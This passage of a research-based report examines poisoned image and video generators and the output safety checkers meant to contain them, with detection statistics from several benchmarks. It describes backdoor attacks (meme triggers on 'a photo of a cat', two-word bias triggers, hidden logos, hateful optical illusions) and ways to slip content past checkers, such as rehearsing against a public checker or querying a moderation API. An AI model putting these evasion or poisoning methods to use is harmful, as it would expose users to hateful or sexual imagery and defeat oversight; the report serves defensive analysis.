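A checker that ships with the model is therefore useful mainly when the model's author is honest. It can catch nudity that the generator produces by accident. It can also catch images that result from an attacker poisoning the training data without the author's knowledge, since that attacker doesn't control what is in the model's folder. If the author is the attacker, the company should plan as if the model came with no checker.

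The company can instead get a checker from another source and run it on every finished picture. The model's author then can't control whether the checker runs, whatever files they put in the model's folder, but can still look for harmful pictures that it will miss. The other two arrangements, using the author's own checker or none at all, don't ensure that a checker runs when the author is malicious.

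An operator's checker is sure to run only if the generator author's code can't reach it. Poisoned weights can't switch off another program, but tampered code running in the same program as the checker might switch the checker off. Running the checker separately and delivering only the pictures it approves is safer. If the checker crashes or returns a blank, the service should hold the picture back. This will annoy some users whenever the checker breaks down, so operators may be tempted to deliver unchecked pictures instead.

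The number of operators that run their own checker can matter more than how good those checkers are. For example, ten equally busy services might adopt the same poisoned generator, with a = 0.9. If three of them run their own checker, which detects 95% of the attacker's kind of harm, about 64% of targeted prompts across all ten services deliver a harmful image. Perfect detection at those three services would lower the figure to 63%. If detection stayed at 95% but two more services ran the same checker, it would fall to 47%.

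Wang and colleagues recommend that hubs and API providers enforce safeguards in the pipelines they host rather than rely on the ones that model authors choose to include. That would protect people who generate pictures on those platforms, but not people who download the files and run them elsewhere. Removing a bad model from a hub doesn't always stop people from getting it. Wang and colleagues found 997 models that Civitai, the largest hub in the study, had taken down but that were still available through CivArchive, a site that indexes copies.

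The choice of checker also matters. Wang and colleagues gave six models from their collection the same 34 harmful prompts, two for each of 17 kinds of harm. The Stable Diffusion safety checker flagged 34 of the 204 attempts, or 17%. Only five of the 17 kinds were sexual, so a checker that caught every sexual picture and nothing else would have flagged about 29%. Most of the shortfall therefore comes from the checker's limited coverage, which requiring it to run would not fix.

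In the same test, four other safeguards detected between 88% and 96% of the attempts. All the prompts were openly harmful, so these results are weak evidence of how well the safeguards would work on poisoned generators. One of the four, Ethical-Lens, detects harmful requests from the prompt alone, so it would have nothing to detect in a request for a photo of a kippah.

### Licences and laws that require filters

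A printed warning is easy to ignore, and some developers of open models require filtering in their licences. Black Forest Labs (2026) says the licences for its most capable open-weight models require filters during inference, when the model is generating pictures.

Black Forest Labs' *Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* require businesses that run FLUX on their own machines to either maintain filters against "unlawful or infringing content" or review the pictures for such content before distributing them, even privately. Human review is hardly practical for an app that must deliver pictures within seconds, so most live services will need an automatic filter.

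The FLUX licence's duty to filter also applies to permitted derivatives, such as fine-tuned versions. This helps because a company is more likely to get a poisoned FLUX as somebody's improved version than from Black Forest Labs itself. The licence makes the operator responsible for filtering, and a malicious author can't leave out the operator's checker.

Black Forest Labs says in *FLUX.1 Krea dev*, the page for another of its open models, that the filters are in the company's GitHub repository. But the standard FLUX pipeline in diffusers doesn't include them. A developer who loads the model that way can generate images without a filter, even though the licence requires filtering.

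The licence's phrase "unlawful or infringing" also doesn't cover everything a poisoner might want to show people. Pornography featuring adults is legal in many countries, as are most pictures of gore, and whether an antisemitic caricature is illegal depends on where the user lives. A company could comply fully with the licence and still show users all three.

Some governments require checks by law. China's Deep Synthesis Provisions, in force since January 2023, require companies that offer generated images and other synthetic media to review user inputs and the system's outputs, by technical or manual means. The duty falls on the service provider, regardless of who made the model. It doesn't apply to someone who runs an open model at home.

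There is little evidence of how well operators comply. The non-commercial licence for FLUX.1 Krea requires filters or manual review, and Black Forest Labs says it "may approach known deployers" at random to verify that these are in place. No results of such checks appear to be public. The checks would also miss deployers the company does not know about, which may include small services running a stranger's modified copy of FLUX.

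## How often checkers recognise unsafe images

A checker that runs and covers the attacker's kind of harm can still miss some images. Researchers have measured how often this happens, mostly on images from untampered generators. Most of those images weren't chosen to evade a checker, so an attacker who plans around one should get past it more often than the tests suggest. A careless attacker might get past it less often by choosing images more blatant than the average test image.

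Many of the published scores are for checkers from 2022 and 2023, which are old by the standards of the field. But in September 2026 *InGuard* still described the Stable Diffusion safety checker, Q16, NudeNet and LAION's classifier as widely deployed, so their scores still matter to many users.

### Misses, false alarms and F1

The broadest test of the older checkers is UnsafeBench. Qu and colleagues compiled 158 search terms for the 11 categories in OpenAI's former DALL·E policy. They used the terms to search LAION-5B, a huge collection of pictures from the web, and Lexica, a gallery of pictures generated mostly with Stable Diffusion. The searches returned 12,932 pictures. Two researchers labelled each one as safe, unsafe or impossible to judge, and a third settled disagreements. After they removed the pictures they couldn't judge, 10,146 remained, of which 4,048 were unsafe.

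The annotators agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47, where 0 means agreement no more often than by chance and 1 means agreement every time. Judging by the final mix of labels, chance alone would have produced agreement on about 37% of the pictures, so this kappa would mean that the annotators agreed on about two thirds. Some of the disputed pictures were probably discarded, but some of the "errors" in this test will still involve pictures on which reasonable people differ.

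Qu and colleagues report their results as F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged pictures that are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe pictures that the classifier flags. In a category that a checker covers, recall equals d in the containment formula, and the miss rate is 1 minus recall.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect classifier scores 1, and a low value for either rate pulls the score down.

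The hate category has 160 hateful and 830 harmless pictures. GPT-4V missed 14.4% of the hateful ones (about 23) and wrongly flagged 42.5% of the harmless ones (about 353). Of the roughly 490 pictures it flagged, about 137 were hateful, a precision of 0.28. Its recall was 0.86 and its F1 was 0.42. Q16 missed 30.6% of the hateful pictures, about twice as many as GPT-4V, but it wrongly flagged only 16.6% of the harmless ones, so its F1 was higher, at 0.53.

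For containment, the miss rate matters more than the false alarm rate. If a compromised generator produces the attacker's image on 90% of targeted prompts and the checker always runs, a hateful image would get past GPT-4V on about 13% of those prompts and past Q16 on about 28%, given their miss rates. An operator might still reject GPT-4V because of its false alarms, but ordinary traffic should produce far fewer of them, because the harmless pictures in this test all came from searches for unsafe content.

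Both classifiers missed some neo-Nazi and antisemitic symbols, including a swastika tattoo and the "Happy Merchant", an antisemitic caricature that circulates as a meme.

### What the older checkers caught

The table gives F1 scores for six of the 11 categories, with real and generated pictures combined. A dash means Qu and colleagues judged that the classifier doesn't cover that category.

| Classifier | Sexual | Shocking | Violence | Self-harm | Harassment | Hate |
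|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | – | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| MultiHeaded | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.43 | – | – | 0.29 |
| Stable Diffusion safety checker | 0.79 | – | – | – | – | – |
| LAION NSFW detector | 0.74 | – | – | – | 0.45 | – |
| NudeNet | 0.62 | – | – | – | – | – |
| LLaVA | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4V | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
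| Flagging every picture | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

Qu and colleagues conclude that checkers recognise sexual and shocking images much more effectively than images of self-harm, harassment or hate. The average score is close to 0.8 for sexual and shocking images, about 0.5 for self-harm, 0.43 for harassment and 0.35 for hate.

Part of this gap arises because the categories contain different proportions of unsafe pictures. About 65% of the pictures in the sexual category are unsafe, but only 16% of those in the hate category, so a classifier that called every picture unsafe would get an F1 of 0.79 on the first and 0.28 on the second. The last row of the table, which is not from the paper, gives this score for each category, calculated from the number of safe and unsafe pictures.

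On sexual images, the Stable Diffusion checker only matched that score, and NudeNet fell short of it. Both are still more useful than a checker that blocks everything, but an F1 near 0.8 in this category doesn't mean a checker catches 80% of pornography. GPT-4V beat the last row in every category, by the widest margin on harassment. LLaVA did worse than the last row on harassment and hate.

GPT-4V had an overall F1 of 0.71, compared with 0.56 for InstructBLIP and 0.55 for LLaVA, but its score depended on the wording of the prompt. It scored 0.61 when simply asked to classify the image, 0.68 when the prompt also included definitions of the harm, and 0.71 when the prompt also told it to forget its own definition. Q16 and NudeNet, which are commonly used together, scored 0.665 across the categories they cover between them.

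Training on relevant pictures helped a lot. Qu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA on 80% of their labelled pictures to make PerspectiveVision, which scored 0.84 on the other 20%, against 0.72 for GPT-4V. On five collections of pictures from other sources, the two were almost level, at 0.84 and 0.83. A simpler classifier, trained on top of CLIP with the same pictures, scored 0.86 on the 20% but averaged only 0.75 on the other collections. A vendor's test score can likewise overstate how well a checker handles pictures from elsewhere if the test and training pictures come from the same source.

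### Generated pictures and paintings

An output checker is used only on generated images, so scores on photographs from the web can overstate its performance. The Stable Diffusion checker scored 0.83 on real sexual images and 0.73 on generated ones. LAION's detector fell from 0.78 to 0.68, and NudeNet from 0.65 to 0.60. MultiHeaded, which was trained on generated images, improved from 0.69 to 0.82.

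The mix of pictures also complicates this comparison. In the sexual category, 69% of the real pictures were unsafe, compared with 61% of the generated ones. A checker that flagged every picture would therefore score 0.82 on the real pictures and 0.76 on the generated ones, so the mix alone could explain about half of the Stable Diffusion checker's drop in score.

A small experiment that kept the content the same gives better evidence that style matters. Qu and colleagues took real photographs that the classifiers had correctly flagged as sexual or violent and used Stable Diffusion to turn them into oil paintings, with six strengths of the painted style. They also made grids of 4, 9 and 16 small pictures, because Lexica contains many images in that layout. After removing photographs whose content had changed, they had 17 originals and 153 altered versions. NudeNet, LAION's detector and Q16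 generally made more mistakes as the painted style grew stronger and the grids grew larger. Seventeen originals are too few for precise error rates.

A poisoner could exploit this weakness without technical skill by choosing a painted nude instead of a photographic one. Some people would find the painting less offensive. Qu and colleagues acknowledge this issue but counted such pictures as unsafe if they showed unsafe content.

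They also added faint noise to pictures that each classifier had got right. Random noise had almost no effect. When they instead used a classifier's own internals to compute noise that would mislead it, one method left the five conventional classifiers correct on at most 0.3% of the pictures. LLaVA was still correct on 59% to 71%, and PerspectiveVision on 89% to 93%. Accuracy on ordinary pictures is therefore a poor guide to how well a checker withstands a deliberate attack by someone who has a copy of it.

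### Unsafe pictures from innocent prompts

Most of these tests use pictures without considering the prompts that produced them. A victim of a compromised generator types something innocent, and the closest equivalent in ordinary testing is a contest that ran from July to October 2023, described in *Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024). Members of the public looked for harmless-seeming prompts that produced harmful images. The contest website showed them up to 12 pictures for each prompt, from DALL·E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion. One participant got a bloody picture from "a slightly stubbed toe, nothing gory". Eighty-eight people submitted 1,518 pairs of prompts and pictures, and five professional raters judged each pair.

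The raters judged about 70% of the pictures unsafe. The Stable Diffusion safety checker flagged 40% of those, along with about 4% of the safe ones. This 40% is c × d in the containment formula rather than d alone, because the unsafe pictures included gore, which the checker doesn't cover. With a = 0.9, a poisoned generator that produced a similar mix of unsafe images would deliver one on 54% of targeted prompts.

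Limited coverage explains only part of the shortfall. At least two raters labelled 805 of the pictures as sexual, and the checker flagged about 450 pictures of any kind. Even if everything it flagged was sexual, it caught at most about 56% of the sexual images.

Art styles may again be part of the reason. The words most strongly associated with sexual images in the contest included "art", "illustration" and the names of popular fantasy illustrators. The generators also had some safety filtering of their own. If it blocked the most obvious pictures before participants saw them, the remaining ones were harder to recognise than average, and the checker might do better on an unfiltered generator.

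Quaye and colleagues used a different set of checkers for their main results, made up of seven proprietary image classifiers. They counted a picture as flagged if any of the seven gave it more than a 50% chance of being harmful. By this rule, the classifiers flagged 86% of the unsafe pictures and about 13% of the safe ones.

The classifiers' recall was 99.5% for sexual images, 58.8% for violent ones and 30% for hateful ones. The last figure is very uncertain because it is based on only ten unsafe images, of which the classifiers caught three.

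If a = 0.9 and the same seven classifiers always run, a poisoner's sexual images would reach users on about 0.5% of targeted prompts, compared with 37% for violent images. The type of harm an attacker chooses can therefore matter far more than modest improvements in a checker's average score.

People also labelled hate and prejudice inconsistently. Participants marked 36 of their pictures as hateful, but at least three of the five raters chose that label for only four pictures. Participants marked 407 as showing stereotypes or bias, and a majority of raters chose that label for only three. The raters may have missed symbols that the participants knew, or the participants may have wanted points on the contest's leaderboard. Either way, a developer who trains a checker on such labels will have trouble teaching it to recognise hate.

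An untampered generator rarely produces unsafe images from truly ordinary prompts. *Unsafe Diffusion* (2023), which shares some authors with the later UnsafeBench, tested images generated from harmless captions. Its MultiHeaded classifier flagged 0.5% of them, and a manual check confirmed that some of the flagged images were unsafe. At that rate, 1,000 images would include about five flagged ones, some of them false alarms. A compromised generator with a = 0.9 would produce about 900 harmful images from 1,000 targeted prompts.

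### Hateful memes and hidden messages

MultiHeaded is meant to recognise hateful images. *Unsafe Diffusion* reports that in its makers' general test it had an accuracy of 90% and a recall of 0.78, compared with a recall of 0.52 for the Stable Diffusion checker. But it flagged only 44.19% of the hateful memes that the researchers had got generators to produce.

It is fairer to compare the 44% with the 78% recall than with the 90% accuracy, which exaggerates the fall because accuracy also counts safe pictures correctly passed. Even so, with a = 0.9, an attacker who switched from the harms in the general test to hateful memes would raise the share of targeted prompts that deliver a harmful image from about 20% to about 50%. Wu and colleagues' poisoned generators produce hateful memes.

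Understanding a meme often depends on knowing where it came from. Someone who has never seen the Happy Merchant, an antisemitic meme, may take it for an ordinary cartoon of a man rubbing his hands. MultiHeaded's training set was small, so it can't have included many hateful memes. GPT-4V, a far larger model with much broader training, still missed some antisemitic caricatures in UnsafeBench.

Messages half concealed in a picture are even harder to detect. *Hate in Plain Sight* (2025) describes optical illusions in which an image generator works a hateful word or symbol into a harmless scene. A viewer might first see a landscape, then notice that its hills and shadows form a slogan. Of the 1,860 pictures the researchers generated, 1,571 (84.5%) carried the message, 604 with hate speech and 967 with hate symbols. Some messages were obvious and others faint. An adversary can make the message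 harder to see by adjusting a setting in the generator, but fewer pictures will then carry it.

A checker based on CLIP would probably have the same trouble here as with crowded scenes. An operator could also check a shrunken or blurred copy of each picture, where large shapes are clearer, but this would take more computation and might not reveal the faintest messages.

Users may also miss a faint message, so illusions that people see at a glance but checkers miss would be more useful to a poisoner.

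### Newer checkers

Newer checkers do better on openly harmful images. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compares three checkers with human labels on the same 400 generated images. The Stable Diffusion checker matched the human labels on 59.0% of them, MultiHeaded on 73.5%, and a moderation API, which runs on its provider's servers, on 89.2%. These accuracy figures don't separate missed unsafe images from false alarms, but they fit with Wang and colleagues' test of openly harmful prompts, in which four other safeguards also did far better than the Stable Diffusion checker.

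*SafeVision* (2025) introduces a guard model and a benchmark of 2,863 images, 2,213 of them generated. More than 300 images have several labels, whereas UnsafeBench recorded only the main harm in each unsafe image. The benchmark still leans towards sexual content, with at least five of its 15 categories covering nudity or sex. No category is specifically for hate, although "Negative Sign" may include some hateful symbols.

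Researchers also use guard models to measure how often generators produce unsafe images, so a checker that consistently misses some kinds of unsafe image can make a generator look safer than it is. *No Safe Dose* (2026) uses LlavaGuard, LlamaGuard, ShieldGemma and the Stable Diffusion checker for this, and stresses that its rates of unsafe images come from automated classifiers. Using several checkers reduces the effect of any one checker's mistakes, but unsafe images that all of them miss still go uncounted.

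*FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested current guard models on images whose harm lies in what people can do with them, such as forged records, fake login pages and diagrams of dangerous procedures. Most of the models missed these images. One example is a cheerful cartoon poster with unsafe advice about medicine. A poisoned generator could return such a poster to someone who had asked for an ordinary one, and the user might not notice anything wrong.

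The researchers gave each detector 500 pictures that people had confirmed as harmful and 200 harmless pictures of the same types.

| Detector | Harmful pictures caught | Harmless pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard v1.2 | 1.6% | 0% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 5.6% | 5.5% |
| Llama Guard 4, picture only | 14.6% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 4, picture and prompt | 43.0% | 0% |
| ImageGuard | 20.4% | 1.0% |
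| Shieldstral | 44.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL (8B) with a general policy | 49.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 with a general policy | 62.6% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL (8B) with step-by-step checks | 80.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 with step-by-step checks | 90.8% | 0% |

ShieldGemma 2 flagged harmful and harmless pictures at almost the same rate, so it did no better than guessing in this test. That isn't surprising, because its default policies don't cover forged records or fake login pages. The two general-purpose models, which received a written policy covering all ten of the benchmark's risk areas, did better than every dedicated guard model.

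Zhu and colleagues developed the step-by-step checks themselves. They list five ways a picture can be useful for harm, such as fabricating evidence or imitating an authority. For each one, the model checks whether the picture has the relevant content, whether the harm is substantial and whether the visual design supports it. The picture counts as unsafe if it meets all three conditions for at least one of the five and the model finds no harmless explanation, such as a warning label. This takes an average of 1.57 calls to the model per picture instead of one.

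The gain of about 30 percentage points is large, but the same five functions also guided the construction of the benchmark, which gives the method an advantage. The gain might be much smaller for harms those functions don't cover. The zeros in the last column mean no false alarms among 200 harmless pictures, but the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. At that rate, a service that generates a million pictures a day could wrongly block up to 15,000 of them.

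The two rows for Llama Guard 4 are the most relevant to a compromised generator. The model caught 14.6% of harmful images when it saw only the picture, and 43% when it could also read the prompt. But the prompts in this benchmark asked for something harmful. A victim's prompt is innocent, so it would help the checker little and might even make the picture seem more harmless. For a service worried about poisoning, the relevant figure is probably closer to 14.6% than to 43%.

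## Poisoning that takes the checker into account

A poisoner who expects a service to run a checker can choose a kind of harm that the checker doesn't cover, which brings c in the containment formula close to zero. They can also choose a harm it does cover and design the image to score as safe, which lowers d. Several teams have poisoned image generators with content that common checkers don't cover. The evidence for the second approach is less direct.

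### Hateful memes in place of cats

In a 2025 USENIX Security Symposium paper, Wu and colleagues worked with four memes that people use to spread hate: Pepe the Frog, the Happy Merchant, Porky and Sheeeit. For each meme, they collected close variants from the message board 4chan and captioned them all "a photo of a cat". They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2 on 5, 10, 20 or 50 of these image-caption pairs, then generated 100 pictures from each altered model using the same caption as the prompt.

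With 20 pairs, the generated pictures closely resembled the meme in all four cases, and in some cases five pairs were enough. The resemblance grew gradually with the number of pairs. After training on five pictures of Pepe, the model still drew realistic cats, along with some cartoonish ones. After 50, the ears and whiskers had almost disappeared and the frog's red lips had appeared.

Wu and colleagues measured the resemblance with BLIP, a model that, like CLIP, turns pictures into vectors. The average cosine similarity between the generated pictures and the Happy Merchant was 0.77 with five pairs and reached 0.81 with more. For Pepe, it was only 0.53 with five pairs. These averages don't measure how many pictures were recognisable as the meme, and nobody from the targeted groups judged the pictures. The paper therefore gives no direct value for a, the chance that a targeted prompt produces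 the harmful image.

The effect didn't depend on the prompt's exact wording. "An image of a cat" and "a picture of a cat" produced images about as similar to the Happy Merchant as the original caption did. The attack also worked about equally well on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1.

The effect also spread to prompts that the attacker hadn't targeted. After the researchers poisoned "cat", requests for dogs, airplanes and trucks produced meme-like pictures too. The effect was stronger for subjects more similar to cats, which the researchers measured by comparing the unaltered model's pictures of each subject. Even trucks, the least similar of the three, had a similarity score of about 0.60 with cats.

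This spill-over is a problem for the attacker because a service owner who tries out the model may notice it and reject the model. It also worsens the model's Fréchet inception distance (FID), a standard quality measure that compares a set of generated pictures with a set of real ones, where lower scores are better. The unaltered model scored 40.4, and the model poisoned with 20 Happy Merchant pictures scored 91.9.

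Adding a single clean picture of a dog, correctly captioned, to the 20 poisoned pairs brought the FID down to 49.4. Prompts for dogs produced dogs again, and the airplanes and trucks also recovered. For the other three memes, the FID fell to between 40.4 and 42.6, close to the original. The cat prompt still produced images that resembled the memes only slightly less than before. But the clean picture had to show something similar to the target. When the researchers used ten pictures of cartoon cars instead, the dog prompt still produced the Happy Merchant.

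The clean picture helps the poisoned model pass the owner's tests before the service goes live, because an owner who tries a few dozen ordinary prompts may see nothing wrong. It doesn't help a meme get past an output checker.

### Would a checker have caught them?

Wu and colleagues argue that hateful memes are hard for checkers to detect. They note that the Stable Diffusion safety checker rates Pepe the Frog as safe, and they cite MultiHeaded's poor results on memes from other generators. The argument is plausible, but they didn't run any checker on the pictures from their poisoned models, so they haven't measured how many would reach users.

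*Hate in Plain Sight* provides a rough substitute. It tested several checkers on hateful messages before hiding the messages in landscapes. The messages were 39 pictures of hate symbols, including the Happy Merchant, and 23 pictures of slurs written as text. The Stable Diffusion checker flagged 9 of the symbols and 15 of the slurs. None of that checker's 17 concepts concerns hate, so these detections are probably accidental. CLIP can recognize short texts in pictures, and it may place some slurs near the vulgar terms on the checker's list.

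If the checker performed equally well on hate symbols from a poisoned generator with a = 0.9, about 69% of targeted prompts would still give the user a hate symbol. An attacker who first tested each symbol against the checker would raise that share by choosing Pepe, which passes.

A checker that covers hate can catch these pictures, but having a hate category doesn't guarantee that it will. GPT-4o, a general vision-language model, flagged all 62 when asked whether each picture was hateful or offensive. Microsoft's image filter has a hate category but flagged only 5, and a newer Microsoft filter flagged 22. OpenAI's moderation model, which doesn't apply its hate category to images, flagged 2. An operator can run this kind of test in an afternoon and would learn more from it than from a vendor's list of categories.

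Wu and colleagues also tested a harm that the Stable Diffusion checker does cover. Using the same method, they made the prompt "a photo of a cat" produce images of naked women, while "a photo of a dog" still produced dogs. But they show only a handful of randomly chosen samples and report no success rate or checker results. Running the old checker on these images would have shown how well it does against a poisoner who makes no effort to avoid it.

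The closest thing to such a test involves ControlNet, an add-on that guides a generator with a picture, such as an outline. In *Losing Control*, Lapid and Dubin (2025) poisoned the add-on's training data so that a small logo in the guiding picture made the generator produce a fixed sexual image. They counted an attempt as successful only if the result resembled the intended image and a separate classifier gave it more than a 70% chance of being "not safe for work". With 5% of the training data poisoned, the attack succeeded in 96% to 100% of attempts with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and in 74% to 98% with Stable Diffusion 2, depending on the dataset.

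An operator who ran the same classifier at the same 70% threshold would have blocked all of those successes. This doesn't show that the classifier catches every sexual image, because any it missed counted as a failed attack. But it shows that an attack can have a very high success rate by the usual research measure and still get almost no sexual images past a suitable checker.

### Payloads that break no safety rule

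Some attackers may want to influence people rather than shock them. In *Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models*, Naseh, Roh and colleagues (2024) made generators slant details that the prompt leaves open. The trigger is a pair of ordinary words. For example, when a prompt contains both "president" and "writing", the altered model tends to draw a bald president in a red tie. Either word alone usually has a much weaker effect, so an auditor would have to try the right combination to find it.

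The researchers used 400 poisoned pictures for each slant, at a cost of $12 to $18. They then tested each altered model on 300 varied prompts, with 20 pictures per prompt, and compared the results with a clean model's.

| Words in the prompt | Slant | Clean model | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "president", "writing" | bald, with a red tie | 12.0% | 64.6% |
| "professor", "cinematic" | female | 8.6% | 68.5% |
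| "doctor", "reading" | dark-skinned | 18.2% | 80.8% |
| "Chinese", "eating" | old | 43.9% | 68.8% |
| "Einstein", "writing" | wearing a top hat | 6.9% | 47.4% |

The pictures matched their prompts about as well as before. Naseh and colleagues consider a rate well below 100% an advantage for the attacker, because users are more likely to notice something that appears in every picture. Further training on up to 50,000 clean pictures weakened the slants they tested but didn't remove them.

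None of the safety categories in the checkers described earlier applies here, and a new category wouldn't solve the problem, because the harm comes from a pattern across thousands of pictures and an output checker checks one picture at a time. A single picture of a dark-skinned doctor or an old man eating noodles is harmless, and a checker that blocked such pictures would itself be discriminatory.

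A vision-language model can usually recognise the details if it is told what to look for. The researchers used one, LLaVA, to count the slanted pictures, and compared its answers with people's on a sample of 500. LLaVA and the people agreed on 97.6% of the pictures for skin colour and 90.4% for the top hat. But an operator who doesn't suspect poisoning has no reason to check for these details.

A similar attack inserts advertising. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Branding Attack*, blended a logo into the pictures of a training dataset and left the captions unchanged. Models trained on the dataset added the logo to backpacks, walls and other objects without any trigger in the prompt. With Stable Diffusion XL, the logo appeared in 40% to 45% of generated pictures when every training picture contained it, and in 10% to 14% when a quarter did. Targeting one kind of object took far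 fewer altered pictures. When only 5% of the training pictures had logos, all on backpacks, nearly half of the backpacks that the model drew had one.

Reviewing pictures together works better against this attack than reviewing them one at a time. When GPT-4o examined the training pictures individually, it rejected the doctored ones only slightly more often than people did, and about as often as it wrongly rejected clean ones. When Jang and colleagues gave it several pictures at once and asked about repeated patterns, it could find the logo and then recognised it in later pictures. They describe this as a possible defence and leave an efficient version for future work.

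An operator could review samples of finished pictures in the same way. This would require keeping some users' pictures for a while, which raises privacy questions. The operator would also find the pattern only after many users had seen it, which may be acceptable for an advertising campaign.

Jang and colleagues warn that an attacker could embed hate symbols by the same method, though they didn't test this. A swastika on a backpack is within the scope of any checker that covers hate, but it might still pass because it takes up so little of the picture. Such an attack would rely on the checker failing to detect a harm it covers, rather than on a gap in its coverage.

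### Rehearsing against a checker

An attacker needs pictures that people still recognise as harmful but that score below the checker's blocking threshold. These aims conflict, since a good checker's score rises as the harm becomes more visible. Earlier tests found many such pictures that the older checkers missed, including explicit figures in crowded scenes and nudes in painted styles.

A public checker that never changes makes such pictures easier to find. The attacker can run a private copy as often as they like without anyone noticing. Each trial gives them a score as well as a verdict, so they learn how close a rejected picture came to passing. The Stable Diffusion safety checker has this weakness because its code, stored vectors and thresholds are public.

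An attacker can defeat a checker with a high detection rate simply by selecting the pictures it misses. If a checker catches 95% of a certain kind of picture, an attacker who tests 1,000 of them will find about 50 that pass. The attacker can then discard the rest, leaving a set in which the checker catches nothing.

The poisoned generator makes this less certain, because it draws new pictures rather than copying the ones it learned from. If the chosen pictures score just below the threshold, some of the new ones will probably score above it. An attacker who controls the model's weights can generate a large sample before release, see how many pictures pass, and keep working on the model if too few do. An attacker who only contributes training data can't do this, because someone else trains the model later. Tampered random-number code, as in the attack by You and colleagues, could remove the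 uncertainty by fixing the picture in advance for a prompt the attacker has predicted.

Rehearsal is much harder if the attacker doesn't know which checker the service will run. They can guess, or choose pictures that pass every checker they can find, but they can't confirm that those pictures will pass the one the service uses. Keeping a checker's weights secret doesn't prevent rehearsal if the attacker can still get its verdicts. Anyone with an account can send pictures to OpenAI's free moderation model and read the scores, so an attacker can rehearse against it almost as if they had a copy. A vendor can at least limit the number of requests or investigate a customer who submits hundreds of slightly different swastikas.

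Keeping a checker's workings secret isn't a complete defence either. In *Mirage*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that users could get prohibited pictures past checkers whose inner workings they didn't know. Those users could submit requests and see which ones the service blocked, but a poisoner who doesn't yet know which services will adopt the generator has no such feedback.

Poisoners are also at a disadvantage because they can't change what a generator produces once a company has downloaded it and kept a local copy. The company can replace its checker at any time, and the new one may reject images that every earlier checker passed.

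### The nearest experiments

No published study appears to have trained an image generator to produce harmful pictures that a particular checker would pass, and then measured how many passed. Any estimate of the threat's size therefore has to rely on related experiments. One poisoned a video generator, and another made deceptive pictures without poisoning the generator.

In *BadVideo*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) put backdoors into two video generators, LaVie and Open-Sora. They designed the harmful content to exploit a known weakness of video moderation, which usually examines single frames. In one version, an offensive message appears only when a viewer sees several frames in succession. In the others, a background object or the mood of a scene changes over time into something insulting or disturbing. The rest of the video still shows what the user asked for.

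People who watched samples of the videos recognised the intended content in 80% to 94% of them. The researchers then gave videos to four models, first with ordinary instructions and later with a warning that harmful content might be spread over time.

| Model | Detected without the warning | Detected with the warning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation model | 0% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 0% | 0% |
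| Qwen2.5-VL (7B) | 0% | 12% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 52% |

The attack's use of time doesn't explain all the zero detection rates for the two dedicated safety models. OpenAI's model doesn't check images for hate or harassment, so it would probably have passed even a plainly visible insult. GPT-4o's results are better evidence of what the design achieved. With the warning, its detection rate was 2% when given one frame and 52% when given 16, but checking 16 frames took 12.6 seconds instead of 2.8.

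If an image generator's payload were equally hard to recognise and a = 0.9, about 43% of targeted prompts would deliver it past a checker as good as GPT-4o with the warning, and about 79% past one as good as GPT-4o without it. The comparison is loose because a still image has no sequence of frames in which to spread a message. The researchers also designed their videos around a general tendency of moderation systems rather than the scores of a particular checker, so an attacker who tested against the checker beforehand might get more payloads through.

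Wang and colleagues tried another defence, which might also seem natural for still images. They used a model to check whether each video contained anything the prompt hadn't mentioned. It flagged 18% of 50 backdoored videos and 22% of 50 clean ones. Any scene contains many things the prompt doesn't mention, such as a lamp or a passing car, so an unmentioned object is poor evidence of tampering.

*Hate in Plain Sight* used still images, and its hateful illusions come close to the attacker's ideal. Three annotators looked at each picture, and a majority immediately noticed the message in 1,031 of the 1,571 successful ones. In the other 540, they saw it only after the picture was blurred or shrunk. The table shows the share of hate symbols that several models flagged when the symbols appeared alone and when they were embedded in a landscape or other harmless scene.

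| Model | Symbol alone | Hidden, but obvious to people | Hidden and faint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion safety checker | 23.1% | 4.2% | 1.1% |
| Q16 | 84.6% | 25.8% | 19.0% |
| Google SafeSearch | 15.4% | 1.5% | 2.7% |
| Microsoft's newer filter | 43.6% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2 | 89.7% | 5.4% | 0.0% |

GPT-4o recognised every symbol when shown it alone, but when the symbols were hidden in a scene, it missed 96% of those that people noticed immediately. Hints about hidden patterns didn't help much. Even when the hidden message was just a digit, none of the nine vision-language models in the study identified it more than 10% of the time. All of these models are old by 2026 standards, and newer ones may do better.

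The researchers trace the failures to the part of each model that turns a picture into vectors. CLIP gives pictures of the same scene similar vectors, whatever message they contain. It learned from captions, which usually describe a picture's most prominent content, such as the ruined building, rather than a shape formed by its shadows.

The researchers made these illusions with an unpoisoned generator by giving it a picture of each message as a guide, which an ordinary user wouldn't do. A poisoner would have to teach the generator to produce illusions from a text prompt alone, and it isn't known how reliably that would work. The experiment does show that some pictures people find plainly hateful get past nearly all of the tested checkers.

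### Looking at the picture in other ways

Checkers can detect many more hidden messages when they examine an altered copy of each picture. In *Hate in Plain Sight*, blurring the pictures and then increasing their contrast raised GPT-4o's detection of hateful illusions from 3% to 70% and Q16's from 21% to 82%.

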